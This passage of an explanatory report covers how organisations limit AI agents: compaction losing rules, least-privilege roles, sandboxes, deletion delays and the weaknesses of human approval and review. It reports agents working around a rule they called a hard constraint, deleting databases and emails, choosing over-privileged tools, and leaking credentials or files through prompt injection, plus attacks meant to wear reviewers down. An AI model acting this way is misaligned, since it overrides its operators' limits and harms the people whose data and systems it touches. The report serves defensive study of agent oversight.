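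Summaries seem to lose limits more readily than goals because a model writes each summary to continue the task. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 instructions from users. The next summary dropped 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a forgotten feature by rereading its own files, but a ban on touching the payment code may exist only in the conversation.

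The losses grow when a harness summarises earlier summaries. In another experiment, Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. The lost rules do not explain why agents began to cheat, however, because the cheating started before the first summary.

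Limits specific to one organisation are the most vulnerable. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on forbidden requests before and after compaction. No model broke a rule while the full conversation was in view, but after compaction the models broke rules in 30 per cent of runs. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for an organisation's own rules, such as a $100 cap on purchases or a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, which models often respect without any instruction. Most of the limits in the cloud example are specific to the organisation. A model's training would not include the rule that it may switch off only the web team's servers, for instance.

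Ying and colleagues tested whether a missing limit causes violations, using simulated office and computing tasks. They varied whether the agent's context included the limits and whether the agent could take an unauthorised action. In one task, an agent moving a dataset could delete the snapshots needed to recover it.

| | No unauthorised action available | Unauthorised action available |
|---|---|---|
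| Limits in the agent's context | 0% of runs with a violation | 9.33% |
| Limits removed | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the first column are guaranteed, since an agent cannot take an action that does not exist. The second column is more informative because it shows that, without the limits, agents often failed to work out that they needed permission. In a comparison on four tasks, a summary that kept the limits led to no violations, while one that omitted them led to violations in 87 per cent of runs. The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so this figure does not estimate how often agents break rules in normal use.

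Organisations can store the limits separately and add them back after every summary. When Chen did this, it added about 47 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and violations returned to zero. Rules in the system message also survived, because it holds standing instructions that a harness normally leaves out of compaction. Immediately after compaction, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to wait, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of their sessions, the summary had changed the job to deleting promotional and spam emails. The deletions may have continued because restoring the limit does not correct a goal that the summary has distorted.

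Limits can be lost when a main agent divides its work among subagents, even if nothing has been summarised. Each subagent receives the main agent's instruction where a user's request would normally appear, so the whole task looks authorised, as Anthropic points out. In the cloud example, the main agent might tell a subagent to "reduce storage costs by £3,000" without mentioning the ban on deleting backups. The subagent could then delete them while following its instructions exactly. Anthropic checks each task when it is delegated, while it can still be compared with the user's own words, but gives no figure for how often limits are lost this way. Organisations can require the main agent to copy all limits into every delegated task, but this fails if a summary has already removed them from the main agent's context.

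### Why a written limit is not enough

Lim and Neo repeated their locked-file test, adding only a rule in the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the protection in any run, but Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100. In one of those 13 runs, Kimi K3 described the rule as a hard constraint, then reasoned that it needed to work around it.

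This result supports writing limits down, since one sentence took two models from almost constant violations to none in 100 runs. But the same sentence failed with another model, and an organisation may not know whether a written limit will work on its model until it tests the model on its own rules. Ying and colleagues' figure of 9.33 per cent also comes from runs in which the agent could see the limits in full.

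A written instruction influences which action an agent chooses, but the agent can still take the forbidden action. For the most important limits, the organisation also needs to remove the agent's ability to break them. If the shop's agent uses an account that cannot delete backups or change how long the service keeps them, the backups are safe from that agent even when a summary omits the ban or a subagent never receives it.

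## How can an organisation limit what an agent is able to do?

Giving an agent an account that cannot delete backups reduces its blast radius, which is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* treats blast radius and the likelihood of a failure as separate parts of the risk. It describes failures as becoming less likely, while the potential damage grows as agents gain access. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but such access is now routine there.

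### Least privilege, step by step

An organisation can put least privilege into practice in four steps.

1. Give the agent its own identity. An agent that logs in as an employee can do everything the employee can, and the logs may not show which of them acted. Cutting off the agent may also lock out the employee. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, instead receives a token (a digital pass) for each session. The token carries fewer rights than the user's login, and revoking it leaves that login intact.
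2. Issue narrow credentials that expire soon. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists the tokens available from the hosting company Railway, which can cover a whole account, one workspace or a single project. It is safer still if the agent never holds the credential, because code that the agent writes can read any secret stored in its environment. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a broker, a program outside that environment that adds the secret to approved requests on their way out.
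3. Allow reading before writing. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a service in which an agent can read a software project but can only propose changes to it. After the agent has finished, separate software discards any type of change that the project's owners have not allowed, removes secrets from the rest and enforces a cap, such as three proposed code changes per run.
4. Separate test and live systems. They need different credentials as well as different addresses. If the password for the shop's test site also opens the live one, an agent that picks the wrong address will change the live site.

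An agent that can read private information in one place and write in another can leak that information, so even read access can do harm. Google's design for the agent in its Chrome browser limits this risk by keeping two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. Information from sites on the first list can then reach only sites on the second. According to Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, the first release tracked only the second list.

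Permissions can also apply to individual tool calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five things to restrict: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, the details of the call, how much data comes back, and what a subagent inherits. For example, an agent that sends delivery updates might have an email tool that accepts only the address on the current order.

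Some basic questions remain open. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. NIST is still collecting comments for the project. Anthropic has not decided whether an agent that works across several platforms should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, but suspects the answer is a mixture of both.

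### A request for billing access

Suppose the manager who wants to cut the shop's cloud bill first asks the agent why the bill rose last month. The shop rents its servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the agent only needs to see the bills. AWS offers a ready-made role for viewing bills, but the shop could also choose a wider role.

| Role | What the agent can do | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|
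| Read-only billing | View bills | An outsider learns what the shop rents and what it pays |
| Full billing | Also change billing settings, and create, alter or delete purchase orders | The shop's purchasing records are wrong or missing |
| General read-only | Read every service and resource in the account | An outsider obtains customers' records |
| Full administrator | Do anything in the account | The live site and its backups disappear, customer data leaks, and an attacker rents servers at the shop's expense |

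An agent with any of these roles could probably answer the manager's question, so the choice of role makes a visible difference only when something goes wrong. The agent might be overeager and start switching off servers to save money, or it might follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a file. With the billing role, either attempt ends in an error message. The general read-only role is less safe than it seems. It cannot damage anything, but AWS describes it as covering all services and resources, which is far more than a question about a bill requires.

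The IT department can narrow the access further by creating an identity for this one agent and having the billing tool return only monthly totals for each service. It can also issue a credential that expires after an hour, so a thief who finds it the next day can't use it.

The narrow role may not give the agent enough access. For example, the bill might show that storage costs doubled but not which files are responsible, and the agent then has to stop and report what it lacks. The IT department can then let it see the size of each storage area without letting it open the files, although granting the administrator role would also solve the problem and take less thought.

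### How a sandbox works

Narrow roles limit what an agent can do on other systems, but on the computer where it runs, its commands normally have the same access as the person who started it. A sandbox enforces limits on which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code runs each command in a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces. The operating system blocks any attempt to change a file outside the project folder. The same restrictions cover any program that the command starts, so the agent cannot get round them by writing a script. Internet traffic has to pass through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that compares each destination with an approved list and asks the user about new ones.

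A sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. If it restricts only files, a hijacked agent could send out any secret it could still read. If it restricts only the network, the agent could tamper with files outside the project, escape the sandbox and regain internet access.

Even with both limits in place, approving an address can create a risk, because it also approves everything the agent can do there. Outsiders reported that hidden instructions could make Claude Cowork send a user's files to a stranger through a service on its approved list. The sandbox had worked as designed. Anthropic's proxy now also checks that a request to that service belongs to the user's own session. In this case and others, the established isolation software worked but the parts Anthropic had built around it failed, so the company advises caution with custom components.

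### How developers' designs differ

Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, and its coding agent need different sandboxes because they do different work. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two more designs, one for the version of Codex that runs on the user's computer and one for the version that runs on OpenAI's servers.

| Product | Where commands run | Default limits | Who decides on exceptions |
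|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container (an isolated compartment for software) on Anthropic's servers | No access to the user's computer; files last for one session | Nobody; the user has no commands to judge |
| Claude Code with its sandbox | The user's computer | Changes only inside the project folder; no network | The user |
| Codex on a computer | The user's computer | Changes only inside the project folder; no network | The user or an automated reviewer |
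| Codex in the cloud | A container on OpenAI's servers | No access to the user's computer; no network once the agent starts | Whoever configures the environment |

The chat service can do the least damage, but it cannot work on a project stored on the user's machine. Claude Code can, so it relies partly on the user to judge requests to cross the boundary. Anthropic considers this workable because most of those users are programmers who can read the commands. Most Claude Cowork users can't, so Anthropic runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with access only to the folders the user has chosen and the agent's own settings. Administrators can restrict which folders are available.

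When Codex runs in the cloud, a setup phase with internet access installs software, using any passwords it needs. OpenAI's system removes those passwords before the agent starts, so a hijacked agent cannot leak them.

Sandboxes also reduce interruptions, since an agent that cannot reach anything important needs to ask permission less often. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland (2026) report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that at Cursor, another maker of coding agents, sandboxed agents stopped 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies counted different events among different users, so the gap does not show that Anthropic's sandbox is better. Neither figure measures safety, because a sandbox with a serious security flaw could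 remove just as many prompts.

### Making mistakes recoverable

Some tasks need a dangerous permission. An agent that manages databases may have to delete old ones, and a narrow role cannot ensure that it deletes only the right ones. For these tasks, an organisation can add protection in the systems that receive the agent's requests, where the agent cannot switch it off.

Delayed deletion is the simplest example. Railway's website already kept deleted storage for 48 hours so that customers could restore it, but its API (the route that programs use) deleted storage immediately. After an agent used the API to delete a customer's live database, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for the API. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours and the agent's credentials don't let it shorten the delay.

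The incident also shows why the cloud service itself should require a named person's confirmation before it deletes a database. An approval prompt in the harness covers only the actions that the harness identifies as needing approval, and an agent may find another route to the same system. A check in the service applies whichever route the agent takes. To protect evidence, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

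Spending caps work the same way. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives the example of a rule that blocks any purchase over $500 and requires the user's confirmation for those between $100 and $500. The rule applies to each purchase separately, so an agent could still make 50 purchases of $99 and spend $4,950 without asking anyone. A cap on total spending per day or task closes this gap, and the bank or supplier is well placed to enforce it.

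Backups are the last resort, and they need protection from the agent too. When the agent deleted the database at Railway, the deletion spread to the customer's backups and made them look unavailable. Railway recovered the data and now delays the deletion of backups as well. The shop could also keep copies in a separate account for which the agent has no credentials, and practise restoring them before it needs to. Backups can't undo a leak, which only limits on what the agent can read and on its network access can prevent.

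### Why fixed boundaries and models fail differently

A fixed boundary applies the same way every time, however persuasive the agent or its attacker may be. It fails in situations its writers did not foresee. Díaz and colleagues point out that sending an email after reading a document may be what the user wanted or may be theft, and a simple rule cannot separate the two cases. A gap in a rule is present on every attempt until somebody closes it, as with the approved address in Claude Cowork, but then it stays closed for everyone.

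A model can take context into account and may detect an attack that nobody wrote a rule for. But its answers vary, so an attacker can keep trying. In the security company Gray Swan's test of resistance to prompt injection, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was 5 to 6 per cent.

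Models can also fail almost every time when a harmful request looks ordinary. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so they did not look like an attack. Blocking the agent's access to the credentials, or blocking the outgoing connection, would have prevented the leak even if the deception went undetected.

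However, limits on access don't prevent an agent from making bad decisions within them. An agent confined to the project folder can still damage the work in it, so a model or a person has to judge the actions that the limits permit.

### What tight limits cost

Someone has to set the limits on what an agent can access. For ordinary software, a developer can work out in advance what access it needs. For an agent, the only person available to set the limits is often a user who types a request in plain language and may know nothing about security, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out.

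Tight limits also make legitimate tasks fail. Every model that Davidovich and colleagues tested succeeded less often under the strictest security policy. Betts and colleagues found that even basic steps in building and testing software can need unexpected permissions, and that agents kept retrying commands the sandbox had blocked. The agents recovered much better once Cursor's error messages named the restriction responsible. Isolation caused other problems in Claude Cowork, where the whole product initially stopped working if its virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic fixed this by moving the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine and leaving only code execution inside. Customers' security software also could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so the people who watch for attacks could not see what the agent was doing there.

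*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tests of a least-privilege system should count wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks it stops. These problems matter for security because they push people to widen permissions. A refused action interrupts somebody's work immediately, while an unnecessary permission usually causes no trouble for years. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more privileges than they needed. The agent that deleted the database at Railway had found a token for the customer's entire account. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

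Agents can use more power than a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six chose a tool with more privileges than necessary more than 30 per cent of the time, even though a weaker one would have been enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes training agents to tolerate temporary failures and use stronger tools only as a last resort. An organisation can also leave out the stronger tool if it does not need it.

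Limits on an agent last longer when they rarely interrupt its users and those users cannot remove them. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes requiring Codex to run in a sandbox. Its employees cannot override this requirement, but common harmless commands run without approval. Where users control the settings, many loosen them as they gain experience. When an organisation has to grant extra permissions, it can set an expiry date so that the access ends unless somebody justifies keeping it.

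## How well do people supervise agents?

Even an agent with narrow access makes decisions that somebody has to judge. A person can approve the agent's plan, approve each action, watch the work and interrupt it, or review the result. People often call all four "human oversight", but the person sees something different in each.

| Task | What the person can see | What the person cannot see |
|---|---|---|
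| Approving a plan | The intended steps, before anything changes | Whether the agent will keep to them, and obstacles that appear only during the work |
| Approving each action | The exact command or edit, before it runs | Often, what the command will affect and how it fits with later steps |
| Watching and interrupting | Actions and stated reasoning as they appear | Much of what subagents do in the background, and anything that scrolls past too fast to read |
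| Reviewing the result | The finished changes and the test results | Side effects elsewhere, and faults that no test covers |

### Approving each action

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how often people notice a dangerous command when an approval prompt shows it. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

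Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer, an AI model that allows or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The company also reported that the reviewer alone caught 800 and the testers alone caught 6. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
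|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, about 5 per cent. Adding their check to the reviewer's would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many approval prompts. Some of the fall may have another cause, since testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been less careful from the start.

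The experiment has several weaknesses, so the 13.6 per cent figure may not hold in every workplace. Anthropic sells the product and published the experiment in the announcement that made the automated reviewer the default for many customers. The testers had no files or customers of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer working on her employer's database. Each tester saw only one planted command, so it is hard to judge how consistent any one person is. The comparison also counts only missed dangers, so a useless reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. Even so, these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

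Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 in which people were using their own systems and its safety systems had flagged a possible problem. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated reviewer. But an AI model graded the harm, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users choose their own mode.

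People did much better in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry used an agent for a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, and 7 of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach and allowed 94 per cent of the necessary actions. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the 18 prompts, or about 8 seconds each.

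The prompts probably helped participants by describing each action in plain language and naming the data, recipient or amount involved. There were also only 18 prompts, and more than a third deserved a refusal, so participants had no time to get used to approving everything. Supervision is harder for a programmer who sees hundreds of harmless commands for every dangerous one.

Some of the approvals in Yan's experiment may also have been deliberate. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. People disagree about which actions are risky. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Organisations that want reviewers to catch overreach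 therefore have to define it for them.

### Approval fatigue and loosened settings

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its requests to take individual actions. This rate doesn't prove that they approve requests without reading them, because if only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who made no mistakes would approve 99.9 per cent. The experiment with planted commands is better evidence, because it measures how people respond to commands they should refuse.

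Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read agents' permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, since people tend to report their habits favourably. One interviewee said that clicking every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

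About three quarters of the same people said they check requests more carefully when they involve writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it fails when a dangerous command looks routine. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a system that sends its reviewer 5 requests a day with one that sends 500, and a malicious action deep in the larger queue is likely to get through.

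Attackers could create that queue on purpose. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. Perplexity, which makes AI search and browsing products, names approval fatigue as a core weakness, as Anthropic does.

Many users switch the prompts off. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, as of June 2026, show how common this is:

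- 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
- 5 per cent allowed any command at all. Another 43 per cent had rules broad enough to have nearly the same effect, such as one that allows any Python program.
- 62 per cent had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command.
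- 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips the checks.

The 62 per cent figure overstates the problem because it includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" on a harmless command. The broad rules and the 25 per cent of sessions are more serious. A manager may believe employees approve every command when many commands never produce a prompt. An organisation that relies on approval prompts to satisfy a legal duty such as Article 14 should check its employees' settings first.

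Showing people fewer prompts doesn't guarantee that they will read the ones that remain. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67 per cent of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that was asked to approve every action. Overall, the participants who set rules blocked only about 40 per cent of the overreach.

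For another 44 participants, an AI model approved routine actions and referred the rest to them, including all seven overreach actions. These participants answered 10 prompts each and blocked 54 per cent of the overreach actions, slightly less than the group that answered 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out that fewer prompts would help over a working day. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment.

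### Approving a plan

People object to plans far more often than to single actions. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. A plan comes once, before the work starts, and sets out choices the user may have an opinion on, while an approval prompt may show only a line of code.

The 39 per cent figure shows that users engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how well they detect danger, since someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design. In its experiment, Anthropic planted dangerous commands in action prompts, not in plans, so the results cannot show whether the testers would have done better with a plan.

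Experienced developers put a lot of work into planning. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers drafted plans with their agents, argued over the details and split large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately. One said it was better to settle the design early than to change the code later.

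However, many of them then treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done. One developer reads the plan, corrects anything he dislikes and ignores everything the agent does between the plan and the result. A plan describes only what the agent intends to do. An agent that proposes to correct one file may find it locked and remove the lock, as happened in Lim and Neo's tests, and the user would not have known this from the approved plan.

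Plan approval therefore helps people find out that an agent has misunderstood the goal, but it does little to control what the agent does when it meets an obstacle. That requires either a rule that the agent must get approval again when the plan changes, or a limit that blocks the action.

### Watching and interrupting

Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use agents suggests that supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5 per cent among users with around 10 sessions.

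Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but some of the rise would happen even if nobody became more watchful. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who found the agent frustrating may have quit long before their 750th session, and so be missing from the experienced group.

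Most interruptions also seem to be ordinary steering. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the study doesn't count those separately.

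People appear to rarely watch agents continuously. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning as it worked. They noticed trouble through rough signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Some found that correcting an agent mid-task did not get it back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the request and started again. These developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made watching less necessary.

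A year later, the survey by Salerno and colleagues found more active supervision. Of its respondents, 69.2 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when needed, though 40.2 per cent also said they let agents run with little monitoring. The survey cannot show whether people step in at the right moments. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

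Longer runs are harder to supervise. Most turns in Claude Code are short, but the longest 0.1 per cent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A person is unlikely to read everything an agent does for 45 minutes, especially if they used it so they could do something else.

An agent can also stop to ask a question, even when nobody is watching. Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of pauses), collect test results (21 per cent), clarify a vague request (13 per cent), ask for credentials or access (12 per cent) and seek approval for an action (11 per cent).

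These pauses are useful, but an organisation shouldn't rely on them alone. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. Overeager agents are a particular problem because they may not treat their authorisation as uncertain.

The study also looked beyond Claude Code, at the sample of nearly a million tool calls of which 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of the calls. That share fell from 87 per cent on the simplest tasks to 67 per cent on the most complex.

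The figures for human involvement are upper bounds, because Anthropic checked some of Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. However, some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. The data cover a single developer's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and they give extra weight to tasks with many tool calls. They also don't measure the quality of supervision, and people can be "in the loop" and still approve a dangerous command, as 910 testers did.

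Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells agents for long unattended runs, and it argues in the same study that agents could handle more autonomy than users give them. The advice still fits the evidence on approval prompts, but the study has no comparable evidence that people who watch and interrupt catch more of the dangerous actions.

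### Reviewing the result

The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study discussed reviewing finished work more than any other form of oversight. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this by giving 36 participants six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to do them with. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automated checks fail in two, and had a silent fault, which the checks did not detect, in the other two. The instructions warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

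Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 failures (79 per cent), they still rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Laziness doesn't explain these failures, since people did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 cases. The 43 unfixed faults show where their efforts went wrong:

- In 6 cases, the participant relied on the required check alone.
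- In 23, they made only a general check, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to look over its own code.
- In 5, they tested a sensible risk, but the wrong one.
- In 5, their test exposed the fault and they did not recognise it.
- In 4, they recognised the fault but did not manage to fix it.

In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance from a list of charges, and its code ignored refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not. To think of the refund test, the reviewer has to consider how this particular calculation could go wrong.

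Programming skill helped people fix silent faults. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many faults people fixed.

The experiment used short tasks and faults that the researchers had planted. Participants fixed the hardest fault 8 per cent of the time and the easiest 75 per cent of the time. The 39 per cent average would change with a different set of faults, so it is not an estimate for professional software work.

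Professional developers use shortcuts that can miss silent faults when they check an agent's work. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often accepted passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed summaries instead of reading the changes, and trusted the agent more in areas they did not know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and was reassured when they agreed, although two models can make the same mistake.

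People review an agent's work more closely when the stakes are higher. One developer reads and approves every line of code that will join a larger system, because colleagues will ask how it works. Another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Matching review to the stakes is reasonable, but deadlines can override it. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study said that if he had three hours to deliver something, he would test the code and ship it without reading any of it. Repairs also add to the reviewing, because an agent that fixes one fault may change other parts of the code, and the developer then has to review everything again.

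### Does using agents erode the skills that oversight needs?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that working with agents wears away people's skills, and that current agents make the problem worse. If people need those skills to catch faults, losing them would make people worse at supervising agents.

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* argues that when a machine takes over routine work, the operator has to monitor it and step in when it fails. But the operator no longer gets regular practice at the work and knows less about its current state. The better the machine, the less often the operator has to act, and the less prepared they are for the rare emergency.

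Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can assess them. Most turn out to be fine, so the person relies on quick judgements and becomes prone to automation bias. As the agent does more of the work, the person practises less and loses the expertise needed to judge it.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they do not claim to have observed it. Developers often train models on human approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could reward those qualities and make the next model's mistakes harder to notice.

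In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the student's code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to add features without the agent, most of the agent group's advantage disappeared.

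This shows that people understand less of the work when an agent does it, which is one half of Bainbridge's irony. The other half is a lasting loss of skill, which a single session with the students couldn't show. The evidence for that is weaker. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty", and Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link extended use of AI to weaker critical thinking and vigilance. None of the experiments with agents described here followed the same people for months.

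Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt agents more often, which counts against the simplest version of the argument, that people become more passive the longer they use agents. But a person can interrupt often and still miss the mistakes that matter. Dissanayake and colleagues measured success directly and found no effect of agent experience, though with 36 participants they could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

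The claim that using agents erodes the skill to oversee them is therefore plausible but unproven. It still deserves attention because today's senior developers learned to program before agents existed. People who learn to program with agents may never acquire the skill that helped in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and an organisation might not notice until its senior developers leave.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the work is under way. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, since users rarely study explanations closely and may trust an agent more because it provides them.

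### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and how organisations arrange the work. Most of these proposals come from research on older kinds of automation, and few have been tested directly with agents.

The most practical test is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. Airports similarly test whether baggage screeners notice fake weapons. Anthropic's experiment used the same method, and an organisation could run a harmless version on its own staff to measure how often they catch errors, which an approval rate does not show. Feedback also seems to help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent. Practice may account for some of the gain.

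A visible failure may keep reviewers alert only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, but it suggests that an organisation would have to plant errors regularly to keep reviewers alert. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without reviewing any better.

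Other proposals would have people make fewer decisions or better ones. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the reviewer sees how they relate. For important decisions, the software could prompt the person to record their own view before it shows the agent's recommendation. Amazon's Bedrock Agents already lets a person change the details of a proposed action instead of only accepting or refusing it, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

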